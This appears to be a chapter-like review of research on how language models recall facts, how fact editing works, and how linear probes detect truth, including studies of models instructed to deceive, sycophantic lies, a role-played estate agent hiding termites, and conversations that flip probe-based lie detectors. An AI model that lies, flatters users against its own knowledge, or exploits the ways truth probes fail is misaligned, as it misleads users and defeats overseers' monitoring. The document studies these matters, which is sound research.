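Causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, but not how the answer gets from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking parts of the computation in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model and found three steps in this process.

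In the early and middle layers, the model first adds many kinds of information about the subject to the activation at the name's last token, regardless of what follows in the prompt. To read this activation, the researchers converted it into scores for vocabulary words, as the model does after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks at that token cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The conversion to words is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the gap between the two results is large.

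Next, information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt. When the researchers stopped that position from attending to the words that express the relation, a few neighbouring layers at a time, the probability of the answer fell by as much as 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens had its effect in later layers and lowered the probability by up to 60%.

In the last step, attention extracts the answer. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's final answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention output at the last position. That word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's activation, so attention does more than copy the highest-ranked word. Some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) store the link between subject and answer in their own weights. Geva and colleagues found such a head in 30.2% of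 these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. These results support Meng and colleagues on the role of feed-forward blocks at the subject's name, but contradict the idea that only feed-forward blocks store facts.

### Recall in newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts for each. Early feed-forward blocks mattered most in the GPT models and in most Llama models, as in the older work. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect. Distilled DeepSeek models, which are existing models trained further on DeepSeek's outputs, resembled the models they started from.

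Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models recall facts mainly through early attention, but their evidence is mixed. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting the most influential feed-forward layer out of the path lowered the restoration effect by 84%, while cutting the most influential attention layer lowered it by only 8%. They explain the small drop by noting that information can take another route through attention. Switching off early attention did reduce the number of subject-related words the model produced. The safer reading is that both attention and feed-forward layers matter in Qwen. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey from the same year, describes feed-forward layers as the primary carriers of factual recall, which is too general a claim for Qwen models.

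The idea that a fact sits in one layer has less support. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers have to process the subject's name before a model can answer, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing, by freezing the activations at the name and checking whether the model still answered "German". On average, this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, so the older finding that enrichment finishes fairly early still holds.

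They then tried removing layers below that point, replacing Merkel's activations at each one with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", that layer was unnecessary. The remaining paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial token lookup. A third of Llama's paths and more than three quarters of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. For over 80% of facts in both models, the researchers also found another path that produced the same answer, usually longer and ending deeper in the network. It is unclear whether the models normally use these backup paths, because the search found them by disrupting the usual computation.

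All of these experiments take the model's immediate next word as its answer, whereas many current models write out their reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests that this changes how well they recall facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, often mentioned related facts while reasoning. When the researchers put these facts in the prompt and turned reasoning off, the model still recalled more answers than without them. The controls included meaningless text of similar length, to rule out that extra text alone was helping. A model may therefore have an answer stored in its weights even when it doesn't produce it in a single pass.

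### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit it

Meng and colleagues saw their successful edits as confirmation of causal tracing because, on average, edits generalised best in the middle layers where tracing found the strongest effects. Hase and colleagues tested whether this also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at several different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

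A larger tracing effect at a layer did not mean that editing the fact there worked better. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect for the individual fact raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that people usually edit, yet editing the usual layers still worked.

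ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which could leave little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods. They also changed the task, for example to erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. One of the clearest positive results came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer to a prompt with a corrupted subject.

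Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, whereas an editor wants to know where changing the weights will alter the output. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where edits do work better on average.

It is still unclear why an edit works in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle feed-forward block could store any fact, citing evidence that a model's layers can be reordered with little effect. That would explain why edits work in so many places, but a successful edit would then be weak evidence of where the original fact was stored. Hase and colleagues consider a similar hypothesis, but it would be surprising given the evidence they cite that swapping layers badly damages a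 model.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that recall may take several necessary steps, so an edit can succeed by changing any of them, including one that only transforms information retrieved elsewhere. This explanation doesn't require layers to be interchangeable. It fits their finding that replacing the subject's activation after the path was complete made the model stop giving the correct answer in more than 94% of cases. However, they altered activations, not weights, so their explanation still needs a direct test.

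### Facts that follow from an edit

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may not also place it in France, though a person who learned of the move would make that inference. Even the same fact in reverse can need its own edit, because GPT-2 stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle".

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact also updates related facts. The leading editing methods often failed to do this. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results. The editing failures weaken the claim that ROME changes a model's knowledge of a subject. A high score on paraphrases shows that the new answer doesn't depend on exact wording, but the model may still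 fail to apply it to related facts.

It is less clear why some consequences of an edit follow and others don't. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines one possible predictor in Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL, the similarity between two facts' gradients. A fact's gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to change to make the model more likely to state that fact. If two facts have similar gradients, an edit to one should carry over to the other. But two facts can have similar gradients without being logically related. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces unwanted changes to correlations between facts inside the model, which can differ from the connections a person would see.

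*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested more broadly how deeply a model takes up an inserted fact, including whether it applies the fact in related contexts. By its measures, neither simple prompts nor edits of ROME's general type implanted facts deeply, although prompts had done better than the other methods compared on RippleEdits. Training the model on many generated documents that took the new fact for granted often worked, and the inserted facts then behaved much like real knowledge. However, facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained brittle, and the model represented them differently internally from facts it had learned in the ordinary way.

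## True and false statements

A model that has stored a fact can compare it with a statement it reads. It might represent the result differently for each subject, or use one truth direction for statements about cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary. Researchers could use a probe on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on only if the direction were shared.

### The first evidence for a shared direction

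Marks and Tegmark looked for such a direction in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. To get statements whose truth or falsehood the models had almost certainly learned, they built most of them from templates. These statements are about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They also added negated versions, pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or", and several messier collections from earlier work.

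A probe could separate true statements from false ones by detecting plausible text instead of truth. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of statements about cities has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model gives them. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 nonfactual texts that ended in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. These probes were accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide, but worse than chance on datasets where the two diverge. Plausibility alone therefore doesn't explain the accuracy of the truth probes.

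The truth probes also worked on subjects very different from the ones they were trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations. This held for each of three methods the researchers used to find the direction.

For their causal test, Marks and Tegmark wrote prompts with two Spanish translations already marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to mark. They added a direction to the activations at the end of the third statement, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one on the probe's own scale. If D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, then

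effect = (D for false statements with the direction added − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.42. That is a rise of 1.02 across a gap of 1.2, so the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model marks false statements TRUE as confidently as it marks true ones. The test was also run in reverse, by subtracting the direction from true statements.

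| Training texts | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Contrast-Consistent Search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
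| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction learned from statements about cities thus changed the model's answers about Spanish words. In the 13B model, the difference in means did this much better than the other methods, although all three classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The fourth row casts doubt on the claim that the model was using truth, because a direction that only separates probable from improbable text had an effect of 0.70. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this result. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on Spanish translations, so this test can hardly distinguish them, and negated statements would have been a better choice.

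### A second direction that flips with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers had failed on negated sentences, and Marks and Tegmark found a related problem. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for negated city statements was the opposite of the one for plain statements. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they were aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe trained on plain statements might partly detect whether the things mentioned are closely associated. Beijing and China are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

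Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put this into a formula. They gave every statement two labels: τ is +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it contains a negation. Then

activation ≈ average for statements of that topic and form + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P

The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. A least-squares fit finds the pair of directions that best reproduces the recorded activations.

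In a hypothetical example with four statements about Paris, each activation has two numbers, the averages have already been subtracted, t_G is (2, 0), and t_P is (0, 3).

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score, probe from the first two | Score, probe from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | (−2, −3) | −26 | −8 |
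| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −10 | 8 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−2, 3) | 10 | −8 |

The difference in means for the first two statements is (4, 6), so an activation (x, y) scores 4x + 6y. This probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If we use all four statements, the true ones average (2, 0) and the false ones average (−2, 0). The difference is then (4, 0) because t_P cancels out, and the new probe classifies all four correctly.

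Whether an affirmative probe fails in this way depends on the lengths of the two directions. The step from false to true is proportional to t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and to t_G − t_P for negated ones, and the product of these two vectors is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

In the example this is 4 − 9 = −5, and the negative sign means the probe ranks negated statements backwards. If t_G and t_P were equally long, the steps would be at right angles and the probe would be useless on negated statements. If t_G were longer, the probe would work on negated statements too. The formula allows for all the stages that Marks and Tegmark saw from layer to layer, provided t_G grows relative to t_P. It would also fit Bao and colleagues' finding that probes trained on affirmative statements still work on negated ones in more capable models.

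In layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fit, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 families. They found no third direction of comparable importance when they added statements with "and" or "or", or statements in German.

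After removing these two directions from the activations, the researchers could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the new direction they found did not work on other topics. So activations also contain patterns that correlate with truth in only one subject, and a probe trained on a single subject can pick up those patterns.

Bürger and colleagues then built a classifier on t_G, trained it on simple statements, and applied it to the model's own statements in role-play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who must sell a house with hidden termites; in a matching version, the house has no pests. One of the researchers judged 49 of the model's 208 responses to be clear lies and 55 to be clearly truthful, and the other half were too ambiguous to count. The classifier was right on 93.8% of the clear cases, against 79% for logistic regression. However, in scenarios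 like the termite one, the lie contradicts the prompt, so the model could represent it as false without using any stored fact. The researchers did not test whether changing either direction alters what the model writes.

### Compound sentences, questions and altered wording

Bao and colleagues tested how well probes trained on simple statements generalize in the base model Llama-3.1-8B. On statements joined by "and" or "or", every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. Scores were noticeably lower for "or" on three of the six topics.

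They then tested the probes on questions paired with answers, including exam questions from 57 subjects and a trivia set, and the probes worked on these too. By AUROC, probes trained on simple statements tended to outperform probes trained on the exam questions themselves, which is hard to explain if they detected only the style of their training sentences. Some prompts began with five worked examples, and making three of the five wrong had almost no effect. The probes seem to respond to the final answer and very little to the rest of the prompt.

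Bao and colleagues tested a probe in practice by sampling 20 answers to each trivia question and keeping those the probe classified as true. Of all the sampled answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe kept 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those it kept were correct. By these figures, only about a fifth of the rejected answers were correct, so the probe rejected few correct answers, but it kept almost two thirds of the wrong ones.

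These texts are tidy, which may make the probes look more reliable than they are. If these representations depend on superficial resemblance, as Haller and colleagues argue in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a probe's success on a new subject in familiar wording is weak evidence of how well it will handle the untidy text people write.

### General and specific directions together

A probe that fails on a new kind of statement might fail because the model has no general truth direction, or because the probe didn't learn that direction from its training data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that earlier work didn't distinguish between these explanations. They collected five kinds of true and false claims: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical conduct ("I told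 the jury the correct information"). In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds did little better than chance on two further sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For the first set, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer to agree, they counted that as a sycophantic lie. In the second set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. The result on the second set is curious because its labels are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation should have scored close to 1.

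Yet one probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. So one direction does work across the sets, though training on ordinary claims doesn't find it.

Ying and colleagues also separated the general directions from the specific ones. They trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate on every domain. They then removed these general directions, along with others that only some domains share, and trained a probe on each domain separately. The resulting directions were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the rest. A language model wrote most of the claims, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of the specific directions may reflect quirks of a dataset rather than a kind of truth.

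To see whether the model uses these directions, they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

change in [log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)]

The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which means the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07 on average, reducing those odds by about 7%. These effects were small, and smallest where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer, so steering mostly strengthened answers that were already right.

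Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not part of how the model produces answers. The training data could also explain the result. They trained the general direction partly on sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm on these questions. A general direction learned only from factual claims might have steered the model better.

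Further training seems to have made the Llama models' representations of sycophantic lies less similar to those of other falsehoods. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8B and 70B models, but 0.59 and 0.62 respectively in the instruction-tuned versions. Ying and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why tuned models are more sycophantic, though the change in activations may accompany the change in behaviour without causing it.

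### How next-word prediction could produce a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a base model can learn to separate true statements from false ones without being trained to label them, because false statements tend to appear near each other in text and detecting one helps the model predict what follows.

In these small networks, the stored answer and the text cancel out when they match and leave a remainder when they don't. The remainders point in many directions, so no straight boundary separates false statements from true ones until the activations are normalised, or scaled to length 1. Suppose that every activation has 1 as its first number, and that its second number is 0 after a match and either 2 or −2 after a mismatch. The true activation, (1, 0), then lies between the false ones, (1, 2) and (1, −2), and no straight line can separate it from both. After normalisation,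 the first number is still 1 for the true activation but 1/√5, or about 0.45, for both false ones, so a boundary at 0.7 separates them. In the trained networks too, a linear classifier did no better than guessing before the normalisation step but succeeded after it.

Networks that saw correct facts 99% of the time memorised them after about 1,000 batches of training data. They then predicted the memorised answer with near certainty even when the previous fact was false. After about 7,500 batches, the truth direction appeared quite suddenly, and at roughly the same time the networks became less confident after a falsehood. The direction appeared later when 99.9% of sequences were correct, and not at all when every sequence was correct.

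Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order of events in slightly larger networks trained on English sentences from CounterFact. They also tested an ordinary pretrained model, Llama 3 8B. When false sentences preceded the prompt instead of two true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell to less than a quarter. Steering from false towards true in layer 11 tended to raise that probability again, even with the false sentences still in place.

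This shows that prediction can produce a truth direction, though the researchers present it as only one possible route. They trained each English-language network on a single relation, such as where a person works, and left transfer between relations to future work. The experiments therefore show how a truth direction could form for one kind of fact, but not why number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary would share one.

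### The statement a model reads and the answer it gives

Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to declarative statements in the model's input. By this definition, the text "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value, although "France" is a correct answer. The restriction matters because a model might represent a sentence as false and still write it, for example to continue a text in which the speaker is wrong. The difference between statements and answers may also explain why the steering results differ. Marks and Tegmark prompted the model to label a statement true or false and saw large effects, while Ying and colleagues measured the probability of answers to questions and saw small ones.

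There is evidence that a model's output can disagree with the truth it encodes internally. Ravfogel and colleagues cite *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) for such cases. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They paired each of 50 science questions with its correct answer and with wrong ones, then averaged the differences between the correct and wrong answers' activations to get a direction. On new questions, choosing the answer whose activation lay furthest along this direction was correct 10 to 32 percentage points more often than choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

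So these models contain information about correctness that their own probabilities don't reflect. The size of the gap is less certain, because the comparison scores each answer separately, and a model that could see all four options might choose better. The direction is also a weak detector when applied to one answer at a time. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, its AUROC was 0.69, against 0.58 for the model's probabilities. When the models wrote their own answers to trivia questions, using the direction to choose among five attempts gave 35.3% correct answers, slightly fewer than the 36.0% from always taking the most probable next token. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the longer and more varied wording of free answers.

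Correctness may not be a single property either. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues found that probes for correct answers transfer between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail on tasks that need other skills. Armstrong and colleagues' own science direction similarly helped with most exam questions in biology, chemistry and history, but made the models they tested worse at choosing a natural ending for a sentence.

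They also report that directions from different tasks are close to right angles, with most cosine similarities below 0.17, and infer that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. Ying and colleagues give a reason for caution about this inference, because ordinary cosine similarity counts all dimensions equally, while their activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied along fewer than 100. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred from one set to another, and a version that gives more weight to the dimensions in which the activations vary accounted for 98%. Two directions with low cosine similarity can therefore still classify in much the same way.

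### Truth or what people commonly say

A model learns from what people write, so its truth direction may track what people commonly assert rather than what is true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief, and Bao and colleagues think their probes likely capture an overlap of the two. The training account also supports this interpretation, since its "true" answers are the most frequent ones.

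The probes work well even on statements that people have probably rarely written, such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "Paris is not in Japan". This makes it hard to maintain the crudest version of this idea, that the direction measures how often people have written a particular sentence. The model must be computing something from what it has stored.

The model could still be working out what people would generally agree with rather than what is true, and the results of Ying and colleagues fit that reading at least as well. Readers agree that Frodo carried a ring to Mordor, although it happened only in fiction. The ethical claims are labelled according to what people generally recognise as right. If a single direction covers these claims as well as the boiling point of water, "what a well-informed person would accept" describes it better than "what is the case". A defender of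 the truth reading can answer that "true in the story" is an ordinary use of the word "true", in which case these examples don't favour either reading.

Questions that most people get wrong would be a better test. Armstrong and colleagues tried their method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When they chose answers by the models' own probabilities, the five models were right on only 29 to 40% of the questions. In the three smallest models, using the direction learned from science questions raised this by just 5 to 13 percentage points, roughly as expected if that direction mostly follows accepted opinion. When they used a new direction, learned from 50 TruthfulQA questions, they got the true answer 72 to 81% of the time. The models evidently represent some difference between the true answers and the popular mistakes. But Armstrong and colleagues describe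 it as a difference between calibrated and overconfident answers, and a direction that favours cautious wording would do well on TruthfulQA because the confident answer is usually wrong.

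## What instructions and context do to facts in the model

In most experiments on truth directions, the model read each statement on its own. In ordinary use, a statement comes after a system prompt, earlier messages or a document, and any of these may affect what the model treats as true.

A model that has stored the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle may still answer "Paris" if the prompt places it there. The prompt may have kept the model from recalling the stored fact, though it can't have rewritten it, because the weights stay fixed. Or it may have changed the truth signal, so that the model now represents "The Space Needle is in Paris" as true. Or it may have changed only the answer, so that the model writes "Paris" to match the prompt while still representing the sentence as false. The output is the same in all three cases, so researchers have to look at the activations to tell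 them apart.

### Asking whether a statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues tested how much a truth direction depends on the task, the layer and the instruction. They trained a probe on each of nine sets of statements, three of them from Marks and Tegmark, at every layer of four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The last column of the table is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

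| Task | Example | Where a probe starts to work well |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
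| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany. | Late layers, less accurate |
| Counting, six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece. | Late layers, less accurate |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |
| Arithmetic, two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers, less accurate |
| Arithmetic, three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers, less accurate |

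Counting two cities behaves like a simple fact because the model can check each city separately without counting. A probe trained on that task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, where a dedicated probe reached 0.82. The dedicated probe's accuracy drops as soon as the list has three cities, the shortest list that requires counting. Arithmetic was similar, with probes trained on two operations staying below 0.65 on three. Some of this loss may come from the harder statements being longer, or from the model's own mistakes, since the researchers labelled each statement by the correct answer and did not check what the model would have answered.

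The layer matters even for simple facts. Between layers 4 and 10, probes classified plain city statements almost perfectly but ranked negated ones almost entirely backwards (AUROC near 0). At layer 7, the direction that flips with "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general truth direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had found this pair of directions, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair reflects a temporary stage of the computation.

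They then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new probe directions were nearly at right angles to the old ones, while different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Probes trained on arithmetic also transferred better to simple facts. At layer 25, the one-operation probe's average AUROC on the three simplest factual tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement came mainly from probes trained on counting.

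A prompt can change the direction along which a model represents truth without changing which statements it represents as true. Suppose a model records truth in the first of two numbers when it only reads a statement, and in the second when it also has to answer a question about it. "Paris is in France" then has the activation (1, 0) without the question and (0, 1) with it, while "Paris is in Japan" has (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The two truth directions are at right angles, but each classifies both statements correctly under its own prompt. A probe trained without the question gives both statements a score of 0 when the question is added, so it fails even though the activations are as well separated as before. If the question had made the model represent "Paris is in France" as false, the activation would have moved to the false side of a direction that works under both prompts.

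The improved transfer suggests that the model still distinguished true from false under the question, because otherwise no probe could have separated simple facts perfectly. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but left out "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the uninstructed one. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright", the direction still moved, though less, and transfer was about the same as without a prompt. "Answer:" may matter because the model has to respond immediately after it, so the final activation has to prepare an answer.

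### Premises before a statement

A request to check a statement adds no information about it, but a premise does. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how far premises move a truth score. In one example, the model reads a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight. Two premises follow (New York is in the northern hemisphere, and December is in its winter), and then a claim that a particular answer is correct. The measure is

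premise effect = score with the premises − score without them

In Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe trained on claims without premises gave those claims an average score of 0.50. When premises came first, the average rose to 0.78 for claims they supported and fell to 0.24 for claims they contradicted, which is how a truth signal should respond to evidence.

But the truth score also changed in response to text that gave no evidence about the claim. Unrelated premises moved the score about 0.9 times as far as relevant ones, and random characters moved it about as far. When the probe was trained on claims preceded by premises, irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of relevant text. A shift in a truth score after a prompt may therefore have little to do with the prompt's meaning.

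Schouten and colleagues also marked some premises as incorrect, so a model could follow the label or rely on its own assessment. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, an open model, the label had more effect on the instruction-tuned version than on the base version. The researchers suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when its own assessment differs.

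A causal test in Llama 2 13B shifted the activations of the premises along the direction from true to false. The scores of claims the premises supported then fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and the scores of claims they contradicted rose. So the model uses a premise's position along this direction to place later claims on it. The test measured the effect along the same direction it had altered, so it doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

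### Instructions to deceive

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares how models respond when told to be honest, when told to be dishonest and assess statements incorrectly, and when given a neutral prompt. The table shows the percentage of plain, affirmative statements each model labelled correctly.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Told to deceive |
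|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2 | 60.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1 | 49.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0 | 59.8 |

Long and colleagues describe all of these models as readily following the deceptive instruction, but only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B clearly reversed their answers. Mistral-7B's answers hardly changed. The researchers studied the activations of the two models that reversed.

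Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the answer it called for. The probes worked under all three prompts, best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the models preserve the factual signal and reverse the answer only in later layers, so the prompt would change only the answer. They grant that the probes cannot prove this. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other once its sign is reversed. The probe may therefore rely on a representation of the truth or of the answer the model is about to give.

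Sparse autoencoder features showed that the deceptive prompt changes the model's internal state. In Llama, the features active under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under the honest and neutral prompts stayed very similar (cosine similarity above 0.95). A few features were active almost only under one kind of instruction. These could represent deception or the instruction itself, and the researchers did not alter them to see whether the answers changed.

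A more informative test is to train a probe under one prompt and apply it, unchanged, to activations from another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave the model yes-or-no questions with the answer already filled in, once with "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activation at the answer. A probe trained on these activations separated factual answers from nonfactual ones.

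The researchers then added a short exchange before the questions, in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model answers two questions falsely. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe scored false answers as factual and true ones as nonfactual. The probe's direction had evidently tracked which answer was appropriate in the conversation, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, to find a direction that separates true from false answers in both cases. If such a direction works, the model still distinguishes true from false while answering falsely, as one would expect if the exchange affected only its answers.

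Ying and colleagues used a similar prompt to make the model pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on those statements had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary ones. The score should have been near 0 if the prompt had left the signal for literal truth unchanged, and near 0.5 if it had erased the signal, so part of it seems to have remained.

### Facts that change over a conversation

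Lampinen and colleagues used their more robust probe to follow Gemma through longer conversations. In one, a model comes to claim that it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Other models or people had written these conversations, and the researchers replayed them as if Gemma had taken part. After each turn they computed

margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

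If a question's correct answer scores 3 and its wrong answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 from the margin instead.

The margin stayed roughly constant on general facts but became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation, so the probe now rated the wrong answers to those questions as more factual. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about its own consciousness, while it still answered 95% of general factual questions correctly. The researchers count denying consciousness as the factual answer, which some people would dispute, but the questions about chakras are less ambiguous. A conversation that Gemma produced itself had much the same effect.

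Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role, although these results look like a change in the truth signal limited to one topic. When they had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung with the side the model was taking. One extra exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras, reversed much of the change in the scores. A lasting change of belief would probably not reverse so quickly. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects than conversations in which the model seemed to have made the claims itself. Under either interpretation, someone using the probe as a lie detector would get the wrong result.

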